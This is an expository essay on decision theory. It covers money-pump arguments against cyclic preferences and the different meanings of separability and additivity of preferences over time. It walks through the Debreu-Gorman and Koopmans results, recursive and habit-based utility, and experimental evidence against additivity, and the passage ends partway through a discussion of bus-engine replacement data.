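# Non-separable and non-additive preferences over time, and what sequential money pumps test

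## Choosing over time and the money pump

A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves a person with what she started with, minus some money, even though she finds each trade acceptable when it is offered. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test preferences, arguing that something is wrong with preferences that would lead someone through such a sequence. Most apply the test to preferences among things a person can hold or win, such as computers, contracts and lottery tickets.

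Preferences about how things go over time are a harder case. The simplest models, which economists call additive, give each date a value that doesn't depend on other dates, and add these values to get the value of a life or a year's consumption. Many ordinary preferences don't fit these models. Most people value a second curry in two days less than the first, and a cigarette may be worth more to someone who smoked yesterday than to someone who never has. Can a trader exploit a person if what today is worth to her depends on what happened to her yesterday? If so, does that dependence make the exploitation possible?

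### Histories, trees and plans

A *history* (economists also say *stream*) is a complete list of what happens to the chooser at each date, including past dates. Curry on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and curry on Wednesday is a short history. Someone with preferences over histories ranks whole lists, rather than ranking Tuesday's dinners without considering the rest of the week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry mentions an early model of this kind by Frank Ramsey (1928) and an influential later one by Tjalling Koopmans (1960). A *lottery* assigns probabilities to outcomes. Dinner with a friend who makes curry two nights in three is a lottery over dinners, and a coin toss that decides which of two cities a couple will move to is a lottery over histories.

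A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. By convention, squares mark choices and circles mark chance events. Suppose a woman decides in the morning whether to buy the ingredients for a curry. In the afternoon a friend may ring to invite her to dinner, and if he does not, she decides what to cook. Her tree starts with a square, and each branch from it leads to a circle. Each branch where the friend does not ring then leads to another square.

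A *plan* fixes a choice for every square she might come to, including squares she may never reach. For example, she might plan to buy the ingredients, and cook the curry if he doesn't ring. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls this a strategy. The *continuation* is whatever part of the tree, or of the history, still lies ahead. Once the afternoon has passed without a call, the continuation is just the choice of what to cook. Drawing such a tree requires listing the choices and chances beforehand, which is often impossible. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, studies trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model in full detail.

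### The simplest pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the example of a job offer from 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries differ by $500, the candidate chooses the higher rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. When they differ by $1,000, she chooses the higher salary, so she prefers C to A. Each preference has a sensible enough reason, but together they form a cycle.

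She starts with A. The dean offers her a swap, then another, then a third, and charges one unit of money for each.

| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Why she accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | She prefers C to A | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | She prefers B to C | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | She prefers A to B | 3 |

She is back at A, three units poorer, and the dean can start again. In Gustafsson's version, the unit is $20 and the candidate loses $60. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* charges a penny a swap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry, a computer owner pays a dollar each time and his $100 falls to $97. That entry traces the idea behind the argument to Ramsey's 1926 remarks on Dutch books (sets of bets that together lose whatever happens), and credits Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes with developing it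 in 1955.

The money pump works with a fee of any size, as long as she will pay it. Gustafsson therefore adds a premise: if someone prefers X to Y, there is a slightly worse version of X that she still prefers to Y. Without this premise, she could keep her cyclic preferences and refuse to pay for any swap. He faults the cyclic preferences rather than the individual swaps, which may be reasonable given what she prefers at the time.

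The candidate's preferences have to stay the same from the first swap to the last, and Gustafsson builds this assumption into his trees. A man who sells his skis in April and buys them back in November for a little more also ends up where he began with less money, but this doesn't show that his preferences are cyclic, because he wanted the cupboard space over the summer. The curry eater is harder to classify. On Monday she would pay a unit to have curry instead of pasta, and on Tuesday, after the curry, she would pay a unit to have pasta instead of curry. Her preferences seem to reverse if we look only at the dinners. But she may have had one fixed ranking of histories all along, with curry-then-pasta at the top, and on Tuesday she would just be further through the history she ranks highest.

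The dean also counts the A the candidate ends with as the A she started with, minus three units, regardless of how she got there. The candidate could object that paying for A when she could have kept it for free is different from, and worse than, having A and a little less money, and that she ranks it below B. Gustafsson replies that if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choices could show that anyone is irrational. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises the same worry about expected utility theory, the standard theory on which one ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.) Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about a chance one no longer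 has.

That argument, sound or not, concerns options the chooser passed up. But she ate the curry yesterday, so it is part of the history, and it is hard to see why rationality should require her to ignore it when she orders today.

The candidate's easiest escape is to look ahead. In the story she judges each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. Suppose instead that she knows about all three offers in advance and reasons from the last one back:

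- If she gets to the third offer holding B, she will accept it and finish with A, less three units.
- Accepting the second offer therefore really means finishing with A less three units, while refusing it leaves her with C less one. She prefers C to A, and it is cheaper too, so she will refuse.
- Accepting the first offer therefore really means finishing with C less one unit. She prefers that to A, so she accepts.

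She has paid one unit for a contract she prefers to the one she had, and no one has exploited her. Decision theorists call this way of reasoning *backward induction*. The computer owner in the encyclopedia loses his $3 because he does not see the offers coming, and Gustafsson grants that losing to someone who knows more than you need not mean you are irrational. So the simple pump is a weak argument even against cyclic preferences, though Gustafsson and Schwarz can both rearrange the offers so that a chooser with foresight still pays.

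### The potential addict

Foresight matters in a different way when a person's later preferences disagree with her earlier ones. The well-known example is Peter Hammond's potential addict, from a 1976 paper. In Etchart-Vincent's retelling, a person who has not yet started drinking can drink and stop when alcohol turns out to harm her health, drink until she is an addict, or abstain. She would most like to drink and then stop, and she would rather abstain than become an addict. But once she starts, she will not be able to stop. In the decision tree, she starts or abstains at the first square, and if she starts, she stops or goes on at the second.

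A *naive* chooser picks what looks best now and does not foresee her later changes of mind. She starts on the drink-and-stop plan, keeps drinking at the second square, and ends with the outcome she ranked last. Etchart-Vincent uses "naive" and "myopic" for the same behaviour. Gustafsson separates them, because a naive chooser in his sense compares whole plans before she starts, which the candidate in the dean's office never did. The dean can still exploit her, though. She may plan to swap twice and stop at B, then find when the third offer comes that she prefers A less the fee to B, and swap again.

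A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan she expects to carry out. If the potential addict is sophisticated, she sees that she would not stop, so she rules out drink-and-stop, compares the remaining plans, and never takes the first glass. The candidate reasoned the same way when she worked back from the third offer. In the addict's case, this means giving up the plan she liked best.

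Etchart-Vincent counts both drinkers as failing *dynamic consistency*, which requires that the plan a chooser judges best at the start is still the plan she judges best, and carries out, at each later point. The naive drinker adopts her best plan but abandons it, while the sophisticated drinker carries out the plan she adopted, which was only second best.

A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that was best at the start and keeps to it because she adopted it. She would drink, and then she would stop. The example fits slightly awkwardly here, because by hypothesis the potential addict cannot stop, however resolute she is. Etchart-Vincent allows her outside help in keeping to drink-and-stop, and counts this as a resolute kind of precommitment. She distinguishes it from the help a sophisticated drinker might want in order to abstain, such as throwing the bottles away or telling everybody that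 she has given up. Etchart-Vincent admits that either kind of help adds new branches to the tree, so strictly speaking the drinker then faces a different problem.

Ulysses is in a similar position. He would like to hear the Sirens without being tied up and then sail home, but he knows their song will make him want to stay, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, resolute and sophisticated choosers would not act differently in cases like his, where the attitudes themselves change. Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, usually have in mind people whose attitudes to risk conflict with expected utility theory. The example of the potential addict is therefore more useful for showing what the three kinds of chooser do than for deciding whether being resolute is reasonable.

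The potential addict is also easy to confuse with the curry eater, since what each of them wants today depends on what she had yesterday. But on Sunday the curry eater can foresee that she will want pasta by Tuesday, and she doesn't mind, because pasta on Tuesday is part of the history she ranks highest. The potential addict foresees that she will have another drink, and dreads it. This conflict between what she wants beforehand and what she will do later is what harms her, and a person's preferences can depend on the past without any such conflict.

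### Three meanings of separability

Writers use "separability" for at least three things. *Time-separability* means that how a person ranks what happens at some dates does not depend on what happens at other dates. The curry eater's preferences lack it. *State-separability* means that how a person ranks what happens if an event occurs does not depend on what would happen if it did not. Someone's preferences lack it if drawing a blank in a raffle is worse for her when every other ticket wins. *Node-separability* means that choice at a point in a decision tree depends only on what the chooser can still reach from there. Someone lacks it if she now wants a dessert but turns it down only because she resolved this morning to do so.

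The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle of expected utility theory both express state-separability. Gustafsson calls node-separability Decision-Tree Separability, and Hammond calls a closely related principle consequentialism, a word that means something else in ethics.

A person can lack one of the three kinds of separability and have the other two. If the curry eater ranks lotteries over whole histories as expected utility theory prescribes, her preferences are state-separable. She can also satisfy node-separability, as long as each branch of her tree ends in a complete history that includes Monday's curry. If we relabel the branches "curry tonight" and "pasta tonight", her preferences stay the same, but she now seems to violate node-separability, because her choice depends on Monday's curry, which no longer appears in the part of the tree she can still reach.

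It is easy to mistake an argument for one kind of separability for an argument for another. The best-known arguments about decision trees connect node-separability with state-separability, and they are usually made in a setting without dates. Etchart-Vincent confines herself to what she calls sequential choice, where the consequence arrives only at the end and the chooser doesn't care how much time passes between decisions. She distinguishes this from intertemporal choice, where decisions produce a stream of consequences and the date of each one matters. A proof in the sequential setting that a rational person's preferences must be state-separable therefore does not by itself prove that she must value Tuesday's dinner without regard to Monday's.

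## What separability and additivity over time mean

Suppose a history has three dates, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be how much someone consumes at each. A utility function U assigns a number to every triple (c₁, c₂, c₃), with higher numbers for triples she ranks higher. For now only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms gives another function that represents the same preferences.

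### When the past drops out

The future is separable from the past if she ranks pairs (c₂, c₃) the same way whatever c₁ was. U then has the form f(c₁, V(c₂, c₃)), where V is a utility function for the future alone and f increases with V. Kannai, Selden and Wei (2013), in *Myopic Separability*, credit this kind of formula to Leontief (1947) and Sono (1961).

The condition concerns her preferences, which only partly determine her choices. If she spends most of her money at date 1, she will buy less at date 2. Drouhin (2019) points out in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* that past consumption can affect later choices through the budget even when preferences are additive. To test for separability, we have to offer her the same options for dates 2 and 3 after different consumption at date 1.

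This preference fails the test:

U = c₁c₂ + c₂c₃

Consumption at date 2 raises U at the rate c₁ + c₃, and consumption at date 3 raises it at the rate c₂. So for a small extra amount at date 2, she would give up (c₁ + c₃)/c₂ times as much at date 3. With c₂ = 6 and c₃ = 3, this ratio is 1 if she consumed 3 at date 1 and 0.5 if she consumed nothing then.

The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose she can have either 6 and then 3, or 8 and then 2, on the two remaining dates. If c₁ was 3, the options score 36 and 40, so she takes 8 and then 2. If c₁ was 0, they score 18 and 16, so she takes 6 and then 3.

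### When every group of dates stands alone

Full time-separability requires every group of dates, not just the future, to be separable from the rest. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call this "joint independence". With three dates, the groups to check are the three single dates and the three pairs.

Each single date is separable when consumption is an amount and more is always better. This can fail when consumption comes in different kinds, as with the curry eater, for whom even Tuesday alone is not separable.

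Someone can ignore the past when she looks ahead and still fail the wider condition:

U = c₁ + (√c₂ + √c₃)²

She ranks pairs (c₂, c₃) by √c₂ + √c₃, whatever c₁ is. But for a small extra amount at date 2, she would give up 1 + √(c₃/c₂) times as much at date 1, and this multiple depends on c₃. With c₂ = 4, it is 1 if c₃ is 0, 2 if c₃ is 4, and 3 if c₃ is 16.

Again, her choice can reverse. Suppose she chooses between 10 at date 1 with 4 at date 2, and 14 at date 1 with 1 at date 2. If she gets nothing at date 3, the first option scores 14 and the second 15, so she prefers the second. If she gets 9 at date 3, the first scores 35 and the second 30, so she prefers the first. She therefore can't decide how to divide her consumption between dates 1 and 2 until she knows what she will get at date 3.

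### Additivity, and a false alarm

Preferences are additive if there are functions u₁, u₂ and u₃ such that the sum

u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + u₃(c₃)

ranks all histories as she does. Each term must depend on its own date and nothing else. Additivity makes every group of dates separable, because when two histories agree at some date, they have the same term for it and the terms cancel. The preference with the square roots is therefore not additive, since dates 1 and 2 are not separable from date 3.

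The form of a utility function doesn't always show whether the preference is additive. The product U = c₁c₂c₃ represents an additive preference over sure streams (streams without risk) of positive amounts, even though it seems to make every date depend on the others. Its logarithm is log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order, so the product ranks these streams exactly as the sum does.

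A difference appears once she ranks lotteries by the expected value of U, because the size of the numbers then matters as well as their order. Compare two coin tosses:

- One gives her (4, 4, 1) on heads and (1, 1, 1) on tails.
- The other gives her (4, 1, 1) on heads and (1, 4, 1) on tails.

With the sum of logarithms, each toss has an expected value of log 4, so she is indifferent. With the product, the first toss has an expected value of 8.5 and the second 4, so she prefers the first. Both tosses give her an even chance of 4 at date 1 and an even chance of 4 at date 2, and they differ only in whether the 4s come together. That difference can't matter to someone who maximises the expected value of a sum over dates, but it does matter to someone who maximises the expected product, even though the sum of logarithms and the product rank all sure streams the same way.

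### The theorem of Debreu and Gorman

Additivity implies that every group of dates is separable. In 1960 Gérard Debreu proved that the converse also holds, under some technical conditions:

- She can compare any two histories, and her ranking is transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so that tiny changes in consumption don't make a history jump from better than another to worse.
- The possible consumptions at each date form a range without gaps, such as all amounts from zero upwards, and every combination across dates is a possible history.
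- At least three dates matter, meaning that a change at that date alone sometimes makes a history better or worse.

Under these conditions, if every group of dates is separable, a sum of one value per date represents the ranking. The functions that assign these values are nearly unique. We can add a constant to each function and multiply all of them by the same positive number, but any other change alters the ranking.

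In 1968 Terence Gorman showed that we don't need to check every group of dates for separability. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their overlap, their union, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two outside parts combined are also separable. (Gorman assumed that each date matters whatever outcomes we fix at the other dates.) With three dates, if {1, 2} and {2, 3} are separable, then so are the other groups, and additivity follows.

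This explains why the two examples fail differently. Since c₁c₂ + c₂c₃ = c₂(c₁ + c₃), she ranks pairs (c₁, c₃) by their total when c₂ is positive. Dates 1 and 3 are therefore separable from date 2, although the future is not separable from the past. In the preference with the square roots, the separable pair is {2, 3}. If either preference had a second separable pair, it would be additive.

The theorem requires at least three dates and consumption levels without gaps. With only two dates, each date is separable whenever more is better, but many such preferences are not additive, such as those represented by c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂². In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published a counterexample about probability that also applies to time. With two possible consumptions at each of five dates, every group of dates can be separable even though no sum fits the ranking. So the theorem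 doesn't directly cover someone who only chooses between curry and pasta.

### Koopmans and the constant discount rate

Additivity allows any function at any date. The model that most economists use has the same function at every date, shrunk by a constant factor:

U = u(c₁) + ρu(c₂) + ρ²u(c₃) + …

Paul Samuelson proposed this model, known as *discounted utility* or *exponential discounting*, in 1937. The discount factor ρ is usually written as 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate.

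Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied what certain conditions on preferences over infinite consumption streams imply about impatience. Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, lists five of them: continuity, boundedness (there is a best stream and a worst), sensitivity (first-period consumption can make a difference), non-complementarity between the first period and the rest, and stationarity. *Stationarity* means that if two streams begin with the same consumption, deleting that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which stream the agent prefers. This is easy to state for infinite streams because a stream that loses its first period is still infinite.

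These five conditions don't give the discounted sum unless the first two dates are also separable from the later ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues proved a version of this result, and their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Stationarity holds whatever the shared first consumption is. So she ranks what comes after date 1 in the same way whatever happened at date 1, and the future is separable from the past.
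2. By assumption, {1, 2} is separable too. Stationarity moves this property along the stream, to {2, 3}, then {3, 4}, and so on. These pairs overlap, so over any finite number of dates the preference is additive, with some functions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on.
3. Stationarity also means that u₂(c₁) + u₃(c₂) + … ranks streams exactly as u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … does. Two sums with the same ranking can differ only by constants and a common multiplier. Call the multiplier ρ. Then, leaving out constants, u₂ is ρu₁, u₃ is ρu₂, and so on down the line.

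The factor ρ has to be below 1, or the sum for a stream that is equally good forever would not be finite. Bleichrodt and colleagues add a condition that, roughly, what happens far enough ahead makes little difference to a preference. They also repair Koopmans's analysis, because he never stated which streams a person was supposed to rank and unintentionally forced u to be bounded.

### Recursive utility with a variable discount rate

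Suppose we keep stationarity and no longer require the first two dates to be separable from the rest. What remains is *recursive utility*, in which the value of a stream depends on today's consumption and the value of everything after it:

U(c₁, c₂, c₃, …) = W(c₁, U(c₂, c₃, …))

Exponential discounting is the case where W adds u(c₁) to ρ times the value of the rest. A common alternative lets the discount factor depend on what she consumes:

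U(c₁, c₂, c₃, …) = u(c₁) + b(c₁)U(c₂, c₃, …)

For three dates, this is u(c₁) + b(c₁)u(c₂) + b(c₁)b(c₂)u(c₃). According to Fonseca's *Varying Time Preference*, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson (1964) and Hirofumi Uzawa (1968) argued that time preference should depend on consumption in some way like this.

Let u(c) = c, and suppose that the factor b is 0.9 after she consumes 1 or 2 and 0.8 after she consumes 4. Compare a splurge, 4 and then 1, with a steady pair, 2 and then 2. If 5 follows at date 3, the splurge scores 8.4 and the steady pair 7.85. If 15 follows, the splurge scores 15.6 and the steady pair 15.95. Consuming a lot at date 1 makes her give less weight to everything after it, which lowers her score more when later consumption is higher. As with the square roots, the future is separable from the past but the preference isn't additive.

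Economists also apply recursive utility to lotteries, where they disagree about which forms are reasonable. In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) examined which recursive preferences are monotone, which roughly means that a person with those preferences never chooses one option when another is better however the uncertainty turns out. Preferences of Uzawa's type, which Larry Epstein extended to risk, are monotone, but several widely used alternatives are not.

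### Habit formation

In the recursive model today's consumption can change how much the whole future counts, but it can't change how she ranks one future against another. Habits can. A standard formula subtracts a habit h from consumption at each date:

U = u(c₁ − ah₁) + ρu(c₂ − ah₂) + ρ²u(c₃ − ah₃) + …

The habit is an average of past consumption, updated at each date by hₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)hₜ + λcₜ. The number a sets how strong habits are, and λ sets how fast they adjust. If λ = 1, the habit equals consumption at the previous date. The preference is not additive, even though the formula is a sum with one term per date, because each term also depends on earlier consumption.

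To see what this does, let u be the square root, with a = ½, λ = 1 and ρ = 1. For a small extra amount at date 2 she would then give up

√((c₃ − ½c₂)/(c₂ − ½c₁)) − ½

times as much at date 3. The ½ at the end is there because consuming more at date 2 raises the habit she has to satisfy at date 3. Let c₂ = 6 and c₃ = 7. If she consumed 4 at date 1, the rate is 0.5. If she consumed 10, it is 1.5, because 6 is barely enough for someone used to 10.

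When a is negative, past consumption adds to today's instead of setting a standard for it, as a late lunch makes supper less urgent. This is closer to the curry eater's case, though she also cares what kind of food she ate.

The habit h makes the model manageable by condensing the whole past into one number. Two people with different histories but the same h rank all futures alike. Even so, Fonseca notes that the dynamics were quite complicated when Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal put changing time preferences into a model of economic growth in 1973.

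### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

Discussions of discounting often treat additivity as part of a package with three other properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the three, and he does so without assuming that preferences are separable in any way. He defines them for dated payments:

- *Stationarity* concerns preferences at a single moment. If she is indifferent today between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five, she is also indifferent today between $100 now and $105 in a week.
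- *Time invariance* compares preferences at two moments, and moves the payments along with her. If she is indifferent today between $100 now and $105 in a week, then four weeks from now she will be indifferent between $100 at that point and $105 a week later.
- *Time consistency* also compares two moments but leaves the payments where they are. If she is indifferent today between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five, she is still indifferent when the four weeks are up.

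Time consistency is the part of dynamic consistency that concerns what she judges best. Whether she carries out her plan is a further matter.

Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Suppose a person's preferences are time-consistent and time-invariant, and she is indifferent today between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five. By time consistency, she will still be indifferent in four weeks, when the $100 is due immediately. By time invariance, she is also indifferent today between $100 now and $105 in a week, as stationarity requires. Millner and Heal show in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) that the result also holds for whole streams. They add that time-invariant preferences can't depend on the past, since a time-invariant person ranks the futures ahead of her the same way at every date.

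Each of the three can hold without the other two and without additivity, and additivity can hold without any of them.

Preferences can be additive without being stationary, dynamically consistent or time-invariant. Suppose a man values a series of payments by adding what he gets today to half of everything he gets later. He prefers $100 today to $110 next week, but he prefers $110 in two weeks to $100 in one week, which violates stationarity. A week later, he prefers to take the $100 immediately, which violates dynamic consistency. If next month he starts counting later money at a third of its value, his preferences also violate time invariance.

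**Stationarity alone.** A woman has the recursive preferences described above, with a discount factor that depends on what she consumes. The rule for that factor changes every birthday, and she applies the new rule to all later dates. Her preferences are stationary at any one moment, but they and her plans change each birthday.

A forgetful curry eater's preferences satisfy **time invariance alone**. He likes variety but ignores what he ate on earlier evenings. Every evening he most wants curry that night and pasta the next. On Monday he eats curry and plans to have pasta on Tuesday, but on Tuesday he wants curry again.

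The original curry eater, who remembers Monday's dinner, has preferences that are dynamically consistent but neither time-invariant nor stationary. On Tuesday she wants pasta, as she planned, so her preferences are dynamically consistent. Her ranking of the dinners ahead depends on the last one, so they aren't time-invariant. They can't be stationary either, because dynamic consistency and stationarity together imply time invariance.

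An exponential discounter with a fixed rate has all four properties, which is probably why people treat them as one. Drouhin proves that other additive models can also be dynamically consistent, contrary to what he describes as a long-standing belief. Someone with additive preferences is dynamically consistent if changing the decision date only multiplies the weights on all later dates by the same factor, because that doesn't change how she ranks plans. One of his examples is a person who values consumption more in summer than in winter. She can stick to every plan she makes, though her preferences aren't stationary.

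Halevy also tested for the three properties in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $10 or $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, once with the earlier payment immediate and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, now with the earlier payment immediate. More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only about three quarters of those made stationary choices. Among the students who were not time-consistent, about half had stationary preferences. So finding non-stationary preferences in an experiment that asks people only once doesn't show that they will abandon their plans. Halevy's experiments don't test additivity, since no student ranked whole streams.

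Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, imagines a person who prefers fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables. Stationarity requires her to keep that preference if both menus begin with an extra helping of fish. But the first menu would then give her fish twice in a row, which she may never want, even if the second fish would taste as good as the first. Callender finds nothing irrational in violating stationarity this way. His example counts against the separability that stationarity includes, since an earlier meal affects how she ranks the later ones. In Schwarz's case, the date itself makes the difference. Someone's preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity, although she and her later self agree about whether wine on that day is better than no wine.

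### Why economists assumed additivity

Economists adopted additive models mainly for convenience. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute the success of discounted utility to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, rather than to evidence that it was true. Becker and Boyd, who survey recursive utility, similarly say that additive models in general simplified the mathematics, and that economists set aside the question of plausibility to make progress.

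Separability also helps people plan in stages. Leontief had in mind a shopper who first divides her money between food and clothing and then chooses between bread and apples. If food is a separable group, she needs only food prices and her food budget for the second step. Someone planning her life could treat the coming year the same way. The first step is harder, because the right food budget generally depends on all the other prices too.

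A consumer can avoid that difficulty without having additive preferences. Kannai and colleagues consider a consumer with the utility c₁c₂c₃ + √(c₁c₂c₄), where c₁ to c₄ are the amounts of four goods, which can belong to different dates. Her preferences are not additive, but she spends two thirds of her income on the first two goods whatever the other two cost. If the last two goods lie in the future, she can work out what to buy now without knowing their prices.

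After 1960 economists could also point to Koopmans's conditions, which look reasonable one by one but may be more reasonable for some purposes than for others. Fonseca presents them as conditions on how a social planner ranks the consumption of successive generations. The assumption that one generation's meals don't change the value of another's is more plausible than the same assumption about one person's meals on Monday and Tuesday.

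The economists who built the model made only modest claims for it. Samuelson wrote in 1937 that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. In 1952 he wrote that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect how much milk he would trade for wine today. Koopmans saw no clear reason why goods should complement each other only within a single period. Kannai and colleagues count Irving Fisher, John Hicks and Robert Lucas among those reluctant to require additivity. Hicks thought consumption in successive periods is normally strongly complementary.

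Two assumptions are open to doubt. The first, which Frederick and colleagues call consumption independence, is that what a person gets from a meal tonight doesn't depend on her other meals. In their example, a person chooses between an Italian and a Thai restaurant without regard to where she ate last night. The second, utility independence, is that only the discounted total of her well-being matters, not its pattern over time. Someone might prefer a steady life to one with sharp ups and downs and the same discounted total, even if each day's well-being depended only on that day.

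Consumption independence resembles the independence axiom for lotteries, but Frederick and colleagues call the two "fundamentally different" because the axiom concerns outcomes a person might have had, while consumption independence concerns outcomes she does have at other dates.

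## Evidence that people's preferences over time are not additive

Someone with additive preferences can decide when to have a fancy French dinner without knowing what she will eat on other weekends. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested whether people choose this way. They asked 51 visitors to Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry to plan five Saturday nights. In one question, the visitors could have the French dinner on the first Saturday or the third, and would eat at home on the other four. 88% chose the third. In the other question, both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, and 51% chose to have the French dinner on the first.

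So at least 20 of the 51 visitors moved the French dinner forward when there was lobster to come. Adding up a separate value for each date can't explain their choices, even if the same dinner is worth more on some dates than on others, because the lobster adds the same amount to both options. In an earlier version with 37 Yale undergraduates and only three weekends, most students postponed the French dinner when there was no lobster, but 54% had it straight away when there was lobster to come.

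If people cared only about how each dinner compares with the one before, as in the habit formula with λ = 1, adding the lobster wouldn't change their choice, because it follows a Saturday dinner at home either way. Their choice did change, so this comparison alone can't explain it.

### Improvement and spreading

A better-known finding is that people like things to improve. Of 95 Harvard undergraduates, 86% preferred a French dinner to a Greek one. Of these, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two, but when they had to schedule both dinners, 57% put the French one second. This contradicts discounted utility, but a taste for improvement can be additive. Someone who gives later dates more weight will save the best for last, and can still value each date independently of the others. A taste for spreading good things out is not additive, because the value of a dinner then depends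 on when the other good dinners are.

Loewenstein and Prelec combine the two tastes in one formula:

Value = total utility + βD − sE

The gap at each date before the last is the utility she would have had by then if the total had been spread evenly over the dates, minus the utility she has actually had. D is the sum of these gaps, so it is positive when good things come late. E is the sum of their absolute values, so it is large when good things are bunched together. If s is zero, the preference is additive.

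Suppose a dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. If someone has the French dinner on the first weekend and eats at home on the next two, the total is 1, so an even pace would be ⅓ per weekend. The gap between the even running total and the actual one is ⅓ − 1 = −⅔ after the first weekend and ⅔ − 1 = −⅓ after the second. D is the sum of these gaps, −1, and E is the sum of their absolute values, 1.

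| Three weekends | D | E | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −1 | 1 | 1 − β − s |
| Home, French, home | 0 | ⅔ | 1 − ⅔s |
| French, home, lobster | 1 | 1 | 3 + β − s |
| Home, French, lobster | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2β − 2s |

Without the lobster, she postpones the French dinner if β + ⅓s is positive. With the lobster, she has the French dinner straight away if s is larger than β.

To estimate β and s, Loewenstein and Prelec had 52 other museum visitors rate all 30 orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The estimated β was positive for 40 visitors, and the estimated s was positive for 35. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. For discounted utility, the average correlation was 0.38 when later weekends could count for more than earlier ones, and 0.08 when they couldn't.

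The formula fits the ratings better than it explains why adding the lobster dinner changes when people want the French dinner. On average β was 0.28 and s was 0.13, and 22 of the 52 visitors had positive values of both, with β larger than s, as Loewenstein and Prelec had predicted. But the formula implies that someone whose β is larger than their s will postpone the French dinner whether or not there is lobster. So it explains the change only for people who care more about spreading than these visitors typically did.

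The average ratings also count against additivity. In the sequences below, 2 stands for the very enjoyable weekend, 1 for a moderately enjoyable one and 0 for a boring one. The visitors rated 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 at 7.3 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 at 6.1, so they preferred to have a moderately enjoyable weekend first rather than fourth. But they rated 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 at 4.3 and 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 at 5.4, so in this case they preferred to have it fourth. These are two pairs out of many, and averages can hide how individuals rank the options, so this evidence is only suggestive.

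### Risks that span several dates

As with the coin tosses in the previous section, someone who maximises the expected value of a sum over dates doesn't care whether good payments come together or apart. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, tested this with 103 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore. Each student made 41 decisions about how to spend 100 tokens on four assets. Two of the assets paid out if a coin landed heads, one in a week and the other in nine weeks, and the other two did the same for tails. Prices changed between decisions, and at the end the student threw dice to pick one decision to be paid in real money.

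People's choices rarely fit any theory exactly. For each student, Lanier and colleagues therefore worked out how much of her budget she must have wasted if her preferences had a given property. The table gives the share of students whose choices fit each property if we allow them to waste up to 5% of their budgets.

| Description of the student | Share who fit |
|---|---|
| She maximises some utility function | 90.3% |
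| She also treats heads and tails alike and prefers earlier payments | 79.6% |
| In addition, she prefers good payments to fall on different sides of the coin | 75.7% |
| Instead, she prefers them to fall on the same side | 26.2% |
| She treats heads and tails alike and doesn't care which side they fall on, as additivity implies | 22.3% |

More than three quarters of the students therefore depart from what additivity implies, and 43.7% still do if we allow them to waste 10%. Lanier and colleagues note that an experiment on a representative sample of Danes also found a preference for keeping good payments apart.

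This doesn't show that the students would rank sure streams non-additively. Someone can rank sure streams by a sum without ranking lotteries by the expected value of that sum, as with the product c₁c₂c₃. For example, suppose a student ranks lotteries by the average of the square root of u(c₁) + ρu(c₂) across the two sides of the coin. She ranks sure streams additively, but the square root makes her averse to risk about the total, so she prefers good payments to fall on different sides.

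The same qualification applies to a well-known set of field data. In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled how Harold Zuercher, who managed maintenance for a fleet of city buses, decided when to replace an engine. Replacing an engine costs a lot immediately, while keeping it means higher maintenance costs later. Rust assumed that Zuercher was risk-neutral and had preferences that were additive over time. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimated a more general model with one parameter for risk and another for variation over time. If the two parameters are equal, the preferences are time-separable.

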